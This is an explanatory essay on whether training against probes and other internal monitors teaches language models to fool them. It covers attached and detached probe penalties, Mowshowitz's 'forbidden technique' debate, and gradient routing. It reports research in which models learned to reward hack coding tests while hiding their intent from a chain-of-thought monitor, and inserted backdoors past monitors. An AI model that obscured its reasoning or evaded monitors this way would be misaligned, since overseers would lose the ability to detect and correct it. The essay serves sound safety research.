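# Supervising a neural network's internals instead of its outputs: does it stop models from learning to fool the supervisor?

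## What it means to supervise a network's internals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights by judging the network's outputs. They compare its answers with correct ones, or have people or other programs rate them, and then adjust the weights to make better-rated answers more likely. Supervising a network's internals means also using the numbers it computes on its way to an answer as evidence. Most of the interest in this comes from AI safety research, because an answer can look honest or harmless whatever process produced it.

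Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, note that a detector that works on a network's internals can reward a good process as well as a good output. They also warn that a monitor may become unreliable once it is used as a training target. Researchers disagree about how widely this problem applies, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly how the internal evidence is used in training.

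### Weights, activations and probes

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a number called the objective. In supervised learning, the objective is the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward. The model (here also called the policy) generates its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the objective would change if that weight increased slightly. Training changes the weights slightly in the direction that improves the objective, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

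Backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through the network's layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error signal pushes the network's internal features only in directions that reduce the error, so training doesn't favor either of two features that reduce it equally well. For example, if every waterbird in a set of training photographs has water behind it, the labels don't favor the bird over the background.

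Activations are the numbers that a network's intermediate layers output. A language model produces one list of them per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and in a mid-sized model each list has several thousand entries. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space, called concept directions. The simplest way to find one for harmfulness, for example, is to subtract the average activations on harmless answers from the average on harmful answers. Some concepts have a curved or many-dimensional shape that a single direction captures only in part.

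A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. A linear probe computes $z = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a list of fitted coefficients and $b$ a constant. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) fitted harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, with a score above zero meaning "harmful". They gave each token the label of its whole completion, so the probes learned from many wrong labels, since most harmful completions contain plenty of innocuous words.

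### When a measure becomes a target

Errors like these matter much more once the score enters the objective. A judge that misses one bad answer in ten, more or less at random, is decent at judging a model that has never trained against it. If its verdicts become part of the reward, training raises the share of answers that earn good verdicts, including the bad ones the judge misses. The one-in-ten rate applied to the old mix of answers and is a poor guide to the rate on the new one.

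This is Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with exams. A student's marks normally track understanding, but a student with a strong enough incentive may also cheat, which raises the marks without improving understanding. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that as training pushes harder on the proxy, the true objective first improves and then gets worse. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards, and found it in 19.3% of their experiments. At least in toy settings, then, an imperfect measure can often be optimised without this decline, so the law is better read as describing a risk than a certainty.

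The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking in terms that fit language models. Let $r^*$ be the reward developers want to maximise and $\tilde r$ the proxy they can compute. The difference $r^* - \tilde r$ is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score well on $\tilde r$ and badly on $r^*$.

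*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in a small experiment on a five-by-five grid with two target squares, one wanted (the diamond) and one unwanted (the ghost). The reward function could identify the square the agent reached only if that square was under oversight in that episode, and the agent could see which squares were. A baseline agent, trained in the ordinary way, received −1 for reaching an overseen ghost and +1 for reaching a target square in any other case. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts otherwise, which maximised the reward as written.

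Libon and colleagues suggest that superficial compliance could be harder when the objective covers internals. This is plausible, since a model can easily change its wording, but changing how it represents what it is doing may be harder. However, a probe's score is still a proxy and can differ from what the probe is meant to measure.

### The ways in

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists several quite different things people mean by "using internals in training".

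The most direct method is to put a probe's score into the loss and let gradients flow through the probe into the activations, in which case the score is called *attached*. Libon and colleagues do this by adding $\max(0,\ 1 + z)$ to the loss for each token of a completion the model has just generated, where $z$ is the probe's score for that token. A token with a score of 2 adds 3, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. When the probe was frozen throughout training, they found that the activations soon moved to the probe's "harmless" side while the harmful behaviour continued. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law.

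A score can also be *detached*, which means it is used only as a reward. The trainer subtracts it from the task reward $r$ as a plain number, and no gradient passes through the probe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) defines the new reward as $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probe scores as rewards to reduce hallucinations.

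Fel and colleagues add a variant that penalizes a concept's influence, whether or not the concept is present. For example, a model that screens résumés may well represent the applicant's gender. They measure how much the model's score would change if the activation moved along the gender direction, square the result and add it to the loss. They call this shaping reliance, as opposed to shaping expression.

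Other methods leave the loss formula unchanged and alter the activations during training. Steering, for instance, adds a concept direction to them. Suppose the training data contain a lot of flattery. If the trainer adds a flattery direction, the model flatters without any change to its weights. This leaves less flattery-related error for the gradient to correct, so the weights learn less of the habit. After training, the trainer stops adding the direction. Bergen and colleagues describe the concept as "explained away". Ablation during training instead deletes the activations' component along an unwanted direction, so that what the model learns cannot depend on it.

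The trainer can also mask gradients so that chosen data updates only chosen parts of the network, as in gradient routing. The masks apply only to the backward pass, so they change which parts of the network are updated without changing the outputs or loss computed in the forward pass.

| Method | Where the label or score acts | Does it change the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Attached probe score | In the loss, with gradients through the probe | Yes |
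| Detached probe score | In the reward, as a plain number | Yes |
| Reliance penalty | In the loss, on a concept's influence over the output | Yes |
| Steering or ablation during training | On the activations | No, though the network being trained is temporarily a different one |
| Gradient masks | On which weights update | No |
| Filtering data with a probe | On which examples the model sees | Yes, on a strict definition |

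The last row is a matter of convention. *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of gradient routing, counts removing or relabelling training data as a change to the objective, because the loss is a sum over the data. It reserves "mechanistic supervision" for using labels to shape internals without changing that sum.

The last option on Nanda's list, which can be combined with the others, is to retrain the probe at intervals as the model changes. Libon and colleagues retrain their probe after every model update, starting from its current coefficients. Retraining keeps the score informative for longer, and it also means that the model trains against a succession of probes.

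### Two routes to a lower penalty

We can use two numbers to see why penalizing a probe's score can go wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that a model behaves badly, and let $z$ be the probe's score when it does. The score is zero otherwise. The expected penalty is $p \times z$, which is 0.8 when $p = 0.4$ and $z = 2$.

Training might make the model behave badly less often. If $p$ falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.2. But the penalty also falls to 0.2 if the model still behaves badly four times in ten and its activations shift so that the probe returns 0.5. The objective contains only the product of $p$ and the probe's output, so it rewards evading the probe as much as behaving better.

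Differentiating the product separates the two:

$$d(pz) = z\,dp + p\,dz$$

At the starting point this equals $2\,dp + 0.4\,dz$, so a small fall in $p$ counts five times as much as an equal fall in $z$. But training adjusts the weights, which affect both $p$ and $z$, so the outcome also depends on how far a given change in the weights moves each one.

The balance shifts further when the task rewards bad behaviour. Suppose each instance also adds one unit of task reward, so that the net return is $p(1 - z)$. While $z$ is 2, each instance lowers the return by one unit, and training pushes $p$ down. Once $z$ has fallen to 0.5, each instance raises the return by half a unit, and the same objective pushes $p$ back up. None of this requires intent to deceive, which is why Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation". The gradient goes around the constraint because the loss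 keeps falling in that direction.

Their general version covers a model that writes a whole response. A model with weights $\theta$ gives a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$. At step $t$ the probe returns $z_t$, a function $\rho$ converts that score into a cost of zero or more, and a factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later steps. The expected cost is

$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \rho(z_t)\Big]$$

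and, when the probe works on the activations of the model in training, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \rho(z_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \rho'(z_t)\, \nabla_\theta z_t\Big]$$

The term containing $\log \pi_\theta$ corresponds to $z\,dp$. It weights each response by its cost, so a step against it makes costly responses rarer. The logarithm appears because a change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, and the expectation already multiplies by the probability. The term containing $\nabla_\theta z_t$ corresponds to $p\,dz$. A step against it changes the score that a given response receives.

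Detaching the score deletes the $\nabla_\theta z_t$ term. In the small example only $2\,dp$ remains, and no term acts directly on $z$. The score can still change, though, because detachment "does not freeze the reader", as Fel and colleagues put it. The weights that determine how often the model behaves badly also produce the activations, so each update may shift $z$ as a side effect, and the next round of rewards uses the shifted value.

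A model can also evade a detached score without any drift. Bad behaviour usually comes in several forms, and the probe will not score them equally. Suppose half of the bad responses score 3 and the other half score 1. The average is 2 and the expected penalty is 0.8, as before. If the model switches entirely to the form that scores 1, the penalty halves to 0.4 while $p$ stays at 0.4. The $\log \pi_\theta$ term rewards that switch just as it rewards better behaviour. Scoring the text with activations from an unchanging copy of the model, called a frozen reader, would stop the drift because a given text would always get the same score, but the model could still switch to the lower-scoring form.

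Not every push on $z$ is an evasion. The small example treats $p$ and $z$ as independent, but in a real network the later layers compute the answer from the same activations that the probe scores. Moving those activations away from "harmful" may therefore change what the model writes, which is what people who train with attached scores rely on. Experiments are needed to determine whether this effect is stronger than evasion.

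### What escaping the pressure would mean

A method puts no pressure on the model to fool the supervisor if no update rewards the model for making the supervisor wrong. The test is whether, with the rate of bad behaviour held fixed, any training step would still favour a version of the model that the supervisor misreads. With an attached score, training does favour such a version, through the $p\,dz$ term. Detaching the score removes that direct push, but training still favours bad responses that happen to score low.

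According to *Selective modularity*, penalising the bad behaviour a supervisor detects produces a gradient towards undetectable bad behaviour if more bad behaviour improves performance on the training objective and the model can make that behaviour less detectable in small steps. The agenda compares this to a teacher who can catch only some cheats. Punishing them at the midterms teaches the class what gets caught. Waiting until the final exam gives students no chance to adapt, but leaves the teacher with less influence over their behaviour in the meantime.

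Methods that leave the training objective unchanged add no penalty for the model to lower, which is why Cloud and colleagues say that mechanistic supervision "avoids Goodharting". But an unchanged objective may not be enough. Fel and colleagues analyse what happens when a trainer deletes a concept's direction from the activations and then continues training. If the concept helps with the task, the task loss rewards the network for encoding it elsewhere, and a probe on the old direction no longer finds it.

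Pressure can also come from the people training the model. A developer who keeps adjusting the settings and retraining until a probe detects nothing wrong is selecting for models that pass the probe, even if the probe's score is never part of a loss or reward.

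## The view that internal signals should be kept for testing, not training

The simplest way to avoid teaching a model to fool an internal monitor is never to train on the monitor's readings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stated this as a general rule in March 2025 in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the technique they use to study how it did so, because they rely on that technique to detect misbehavior. If they break the rule, he warned, they will lose track of what the model is doing "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going on".

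The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2022. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because such training favours bad thoughts that are better hidden as well as better thoughts. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both passages and agrees with them about language models.

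This view goes further than Goodhart's law. It holds that if training against an internal signal fails to remove deception, it also makes that signal useless for detecting the failure.

### Evidence from written reasoning

Mowshowitz drew on an experiment with text. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text just as they can read an output, and a plan to cheat can show up in it before any cheating happens. Activations come earlier still, since the network computes them to produce each word of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

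In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a language model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests pass without writing the code they were meant to check. A second model read the reasoning, and the trainers penalised any reasoning that it flagged for signs of cheating. The trained model learned to cheat without making its intent obvious in its reasoning.

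The design made this outcome easier, because the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect on the reasoning, and acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) relays an objection from Josh Levy, who argued that hiding the intent was the easiest option in this setup, because the model could keep cheating in code the monitor wasn't shown. If the monitor had also been shown the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than disguising both the intent and the actions.

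The same essay discusses a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues for predicting when this problem will occur. The framework splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict if cheating earns output reward but reasoning honestly about cheating loses reasoning reward. Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on conflicting parts made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. They predicted no such harm when the parts are unrelated, and an improvement when they agree. Penalizing a model when a probe detects deception, in a task that rewards deception, would be a clear case of conflict.

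Later experiments suggest that the danger is broader, though not inevitable. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* (2026) used four datasets on which models can cheat, and left each out of training in turn. Penalties on the reasoning, or on the summary that follows it, led models to obscure their reasoning on the left-out tasks too, so developers can't assume that the damage is limited to the tasks where they used the monitor. But Anwar and colleagues (2026) trained against a monitor using two methods that improved the monitor's accuracy and kept the reasoning from degenerating in several environments.

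*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor sees only the output. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. And because later words depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. The paper offers mitigations for both effects. The same could presumably happen to activations, in which case training on outputs would be less distinct from training on internals than Mowshowitz's rule suggests.

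### The held-out detector

Machine-learning researchers routinely hold out some data from training so they can test a model on examples it hasn't learned from. Bronson Schoen applied this idea to detectors in a comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*.

If a developer trains on outputs and the bad outputs stop, either the model has improved or it has learned to make bad behaviour look good. To tell which, the developer can check the model's reasoning, which the reward did not score. If the developer trains on the reasoning too, clean reasoning is no longer good evidence, but the developer can still check the activations. If the developer then trains on the activations and the probes stop firing, the model may have improved, but Schoen's "obvious possibility" is that its internals are now obfuscated. The probes would give the same reading in either case,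 and the developer has no untrained signal left to check.

Schoen was replying to Neel Nanda, who had complained of an "isolated demand for rigor". Nanda argued that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Schoen's reason is the order in which the checks run out. The researcher John Wentworth avoids Nanda's charge differently, by also objecting to training against detectors of bad outputs. He thinks such training fixes some problems but rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

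In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott uses a hypothetical example to explain the value of keeping a detector out of training. Only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce aligned models, meaning models that have the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails could pass after a tiny change to its weights.

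If the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea at random, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned. Writing $A$ for aligned and $T$ for passing the test,

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

so the chance is 50%. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test, training will probably make the tiny change. Nearly every model then passes, the ratio $P(T \mid A)/P(T \mid \neg A)$ falls to about 1, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

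MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. A person who asks passers-by to translate a sentence without advance notice will probably find a French speaker, but if a poster has already announced the sentence and the prize, the money will go to whoever looks up the translation.

To reach the 50%, the developer must train between five and six models on average, because only 18% pass. Real developers also use the results of each run to plan the next, which brings back some selection for models that pass. MacDermott grants this, but points out that overfitting to a validation set is in practice a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. He also grants that a poor test can't make up for poor methods. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes still has only a 2% chance of being aligned.

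*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?* (2025) replies that the penalty may also change how often training produces an aligned model, a possibility that MacDermott's example leaves out. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better to train on it, even though every model would then pass and the test would be worthless. The choice depends on the product of the two ratios in the formula. The reply suggests that such a gain is most likely early in training, before a model can easily fake the test and before its values become hard to change. It also disputes the assumption that attempts are independent, because if five ideas fail, a sixth from the same people may be likely to fail too.

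This reply refutes the claim that training on a detector can never be worthwhile. But it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether the training was worthwhile, because after training on the detector, the developer can no longer use it to tell a share of 60% from one of 10%.

### Whether all the tools fail together

The dispute became more concrete in February 2026, when the company Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It describes Goodfire's plan to control what a model learns from each training example by using interpretability tools, which help people understand a network's internals. One critic replied that this would be safe only if the developers could identify and correctly interpret every component of an update. Because they can't, the critic argued, the selection pressure would move into the components they don't know about or don't fully understand.

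Goodfire acknowledges the tension and proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before deployment happens once and can use slower, more thorough methods. One candidate for testing is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. It also says the tools may not be very independent, because its most successful ones so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent information. A model that came to violate this assumption could evade detection by several of them at once.

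Nanda also argues that interpretability "is not a single technique that breaks or not". A linear probe may fail while a non-linear one still works, or a probe for one concept may fail while probes for others still work. He worries more about training against a probe that is retrained throughout than against a frozen one, because the constant retraining could produce a model whose internals no probe can read.

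With MacDermott's numbers, a model that passed two tests with the same error rates and independent errors would have a 90% chance of being aligned. If both tests missed exactly the same misaligned models, the second would add nothing and the chance would stay at 50%. Training on one of two independent tests would at worst bring the chance back down to 50%, while training on one of two identical tests could lower it to 10%.

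Some evidence suggests that fooling two monitors is harder than fooling one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When the model faced both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer improved its success rate. But Sonnet 3.7 is an early-2025 model and both monitors read text, so the result is weak evidence about whether two tools that read activations would fail separately in a much stronger model.

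Nanda also replies that the safety community may be protecting something of little value. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental. He thinks researchers haven't yet shown an important use for model internals beyond probes that detect misuse. These doubts weaken the case for protecting today's probes, but they give less support to training on them, since a probe that is too unreliable for testing is probably no better for training.

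### Who has to prove what

Schoen also expects AI companies to assume that a useful method doesn't cause obfuscation until someone shows that it does, which he calls a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". He thinks that if training against an internal detector appeared to solve reward hacking, companies would adopt it by default, even without a held-out detector they could trust. As a precedent, he says that Anthropic originally trained against models' written reasoning, and that OpenAI needed a whole paper to argue that doing so causes obfuscation.

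Nanda thinks companies are unlikely to train their largest models on internals soon, because doing so would require painful changes to highly optimised systems, which they would make only for a major gain. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. Nanda also thinks that outside researchers could easily test whether a published method causes obfuscation, and would want to. But he thinks a critic who shows obfuscation must also show either that the method fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was important. Schoen, by contrast, would have the developer show that a method is safe before using it.

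The companies' own records from 2026 concern written reasoning. OpenAI's stated policy is not to grade this reasoning directly during reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The policy doesn't cover activations, and it allows other training on reasoning, such as deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to imitate reasoning that refers to its safety rules.

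In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken the policy while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. It found no clear loss of monitorability and kept the policy. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). OpenAI had repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and seen no change in its monitorability score, but it had not repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood judged that the evidence against a huge effect was moderately strong, but that the measurements could have missed serious damage.

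Anthropic had a similar problem when a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. That seems right, since the chance that none of the 100 would come from an affected episode is about 1 in 4,000. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on the reasoning being monitorable. Anthropic wrote in its risk update that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes posed no significant danger in this model,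 but showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

These accidents partly support Schoen, though they don't show a company knowingly adopting a harmful method. They show that a signal meant for testing can leak into training unnoticed, and that the damage is hard to measure afterwards. A rule against training on activations would face the same practical problem. Companies also have to keep track of which other tests are held out of training. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* to clarify which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training, and cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

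### Exceptions that supporters allow

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* defends a softer rule, under which a company may train on interpretability once, at the end. It warns against repeated rounds because each one removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect, while further training creates new ones. After many rounds, the bad behaviours that remain are those the tools can't detect. The company would also run its evaluations on the version from before the final step and make that version as widely available as the new one. Those evaluations would stay reliable for the older model, but users of the new one would still have to trust that the last step did more good than harm.

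Byrnes would allow training on internals if the tools became good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. His other exception is based on how the human brain works. He believes that people feel rewarded by the thought that a friend is happy, even when the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must be reading something inside the brain's learned model of the world. He argues that this reading stays reliable because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change to predict the world better, while reward changes only what a person wants, so no learning signal directly pushes beliefs into a form that the reward system can't read.

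Byrnes later added that even if beliefs and desires were kept separate, the reward would reinforce any undetected form of deception the system happened to try, as a detached probe score does. Language models don't have this separation, which Byrnes calls a huge difference from brains. One commenter suggested using gradient routing to create it, so that rewards based on internal signals update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody yet knows whether a language model has such parameters, or how to add them without making it less capable.

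## The view that controlling where learning happens leaves nothing to exploit

A developer who uses a detector only for testing avoids training the model against it, but gets no help from it while the model is learning. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to provide that help without training the model to fool the detector. The trainer uses labels to choose which part of the network learns from each example, lets the unwanted behaviour develop in one known part, and deletes that part after training.

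Alex Turner, who supervised the work of Cloud and colleagues, explained the motive in a talk in October 2024. He said that penalising a capability can give a model an incentive to keep it but stop showing it wherever the penalty applies. He contrasted this with his team's strategy: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

### How the masks work

At each node $v$ of the network, backpropagation adds up the error signals from the nodes $u$ that $v$ feeds into, each multiplied by how strongly $v$ affects $u$. Gradient routing also multiplies each term by a mask value $\alpha_{vu}$, which the trainer sets separately for each training example. The signal $g_v$ that reaches $v$ is then

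$$g_v = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, g_u\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every mask value is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A value of 0 blocks the signal at that connection. A negative value reverses it, so the parameters behind the connection move in the direction that increases the loss on that example.

In code, the trainer replaces an activation $h$ with $m h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$, where $m$ is the mask and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation, which leaves the value unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The two terms add up to $h$, so the network's output doesn't change, but only a fraction $m$ of the gradient gets through. Cloud and colleagues masked a few layers and used one mask for each broad category of data, so a trainer doesn't have to choose a mask for every connection.

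Masking a module's output stops the error signal from reaching the module's parameters, but it also stops the signal from passing through the module to earlier layers. Those layers still receive a signal by other paths, so they update as though they had no effect on the module's contribution to the answer. The 2024 experiments used this kind of mask. *Selective modularity* recommends leaving the signal intact and skipping only the update to the module's own parameters, which lets trainers route in more layers with less damage to the model's performance.

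Deleting a part that the rest of the network relies on disrupts the network, so a short round of repair training usually follows. The agenda also suggests switching the part off occasionally during training, so the rest learns to work without it. This needs care when labels are unreliable, because the rest of the network may pick up whatever the labels miss while it trains without that part.

### One update with three examples

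A toy network with two modules shows what the labels do and don't affect. The developer will keep module A and delete module B. The network's tendency to take some bad action is $s = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of A and B. The training objective favours the action, so the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2$, which is lowest at $s = 1$. Both contributions start at zero. With a step size of 0.1, each example in ordinary training adds $0.1 \times (1 - s)$ to each contribution.

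Suppose one batch contains three examples of the bad action. The supervisor has labelled one "bad", labelled another "good" by mistake, and hasn't looked at the third. The masks send examples labelled "bad" to B, examples labelled "good" to A, and unlabelled examples to both.

| Example of the bad action | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "bad" | 0 | +0.1 |
| Mislabelled "good" | +0.1 | 0 |
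| Unlabelled | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Whole batch | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Ordinary training would have added 0.3 to each module. With routing, deleting B still leaves a tendency of 0.2, all of it from the two examples that the supervisor mislabelled or never saw.

They don't create an incentive to switch forms, though. A penalty on the example labelled "bad" would discourage the action in the form the supervisor recognises, while training kept encouraging the other two. With routing, the unlabelled example changes the network more than the others do, because it updates both modules. But the loss is the same for all three forms, so switching from the recognised form to another doesn't lower it.

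### The argument and its limits

Written out as premises, the case for gradient routing looks like this:

1. A model learns to fool a supervisor when training rewards it for being misread.
2. In gradient routing, the supervisor's labels decide only which parameters an example updates.
3. The loss or reward for an example is therefore the same whatever its label.
4. So no update pays the model for getting a wrong label.

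Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about automated monitors in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, writing that policies which exploit a monitor's weaknesses "are not differentially reinforced".

The argument works if its premises hold, but premise 3 is easy to violate in practice. Even the original gridworld experiment added a small label-dependent term to the loss to train a gate, the component that decides how much each module contributes. This was probably harmless, because the term acted only on the gate and never entered the agent's reward, so the agent gained nothing by ending up somewhere unlabelled. Choosing among many routed models by the supervisor's verdict would bring back more of the pressure to fool the supervisor.

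The conclusion is only that training doesn't favour behaviour the supervisor misses. The part of the network that is kept may still learn some of this behaviour incidentally. The argument also concerns only rewards, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately interferes with its own training. One commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* imagined a model that could recognise which data would update which part of it and use this to influence what the rest of the network learned.

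The 2024 experiments took their labels from words in the text or from the outcome of an episode. *Selective modularity* suggests also taking them from inside the network, by routing on a linear probe's predictions and using its estimated probability to set how much of the gradient to redirect. The probe would then supervise training without adding anything to the loss. It might still become outdated as the model's activations changed, but no update would reward the model for making it less accurate.

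### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing the bad examples a developer can label may also draw some of the learning from unlabelled ones into the removable part, an effect they call absorption. Discarding the labelled examples seems simpler, but it does nothing about the unlabelled ones. They propose that absorption happens in three steps. Routed examples create features in the target region. Those features also become active on related examples that the trainer didn't route, and they reduce the model's errors there. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it doesn't learn the same features again.

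Suppose that in the toy network, labelled examples have already raised $b$ to 0.8 while $a$ is still zero. The error on an unlabelled example is now only 0.2, so A gains 0.02 from it instead of 0.1. If all further examples are unlabelled, A and B share the remaining 0.2 equally, and deleting B leaves a tendency of 0.1. A model trained on filtered data would learn the action from the unlabelled examples alone and end up with the full tendency of 1.

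This calculation gave B a head start. If labelled and unlabelled examples instead arrive in equal numbers from the beginning, A learns half as fast as B and finishes at one third, compared with one half without routing. The amount of absorption in this toy model therefore depends on how early and how strongly the removable part learns the feature.

It also depends on B taking part in the computation for unlabelled examples. DEMix, an earlier method for building networks from specialised modules, gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only that expert on it. An unlabelled bad example goes to the expert for ordinary data. In the toy network, B would then contribute nothing to the output, so A would be trained on an error of 1 however much B had learned, and would learn the whole tendency. Gradient routing avoids this because it controls where learning happens but leaves both modules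 running.

Gates involve the same trade-off. A network that has often run with a module's gate nearly closed should work better after the developer deletes that module. But *Selective modularity* points out that a module can't learn anything from an example while its gate is closed.

In one of the 2024 experiments, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, the word "California", to one entry of the activations in its middle and later layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Shifting the entry's value made the model write about California and other states. This is good evidence that the entry absorbed related features, but it doesn't show that those features were absent from the rest of the network, which deletion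 requires. The question is still open, and Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak.

### The gridworld with little oversight

In the gridworld with diamonds and ghosts, Cloud and colleagues wanted the agent to seek diamonds and leave ghosts alone everywhere. No reward function can specify this behaviour, because on squares without oversight the reward has to be the same for a ghost as for a diamond, and the agent can tell which squares those are.

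They therefore rewarded the agent for reaching either square and used the labels to decide which part of it learned from each episode. The agent had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended on an overseen diamond or ghost, only the matching expert learned from it. When the supervisor couldn't tell what the agent had reached, both experts learned. After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the diamond expert acted.

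Each agent's score was its true return, which was +1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, with a discount for slow routes. The routed agent beat the baselines even when each target square had a 1% chance of being under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight.

The baselines failed in different ways. Cloud and colleagues report that the agent trained with penalties always went to the ghost when the ghost was nearer and not under oversight. A second baseline learned only from episodes whose ending the supervisor could identify. Below 40% oversight, it never learned to go straight to the diamond, however long it trained. Discarding the other episodes left it with a skewed sample, because the oversight markers are part of what the agent sees.

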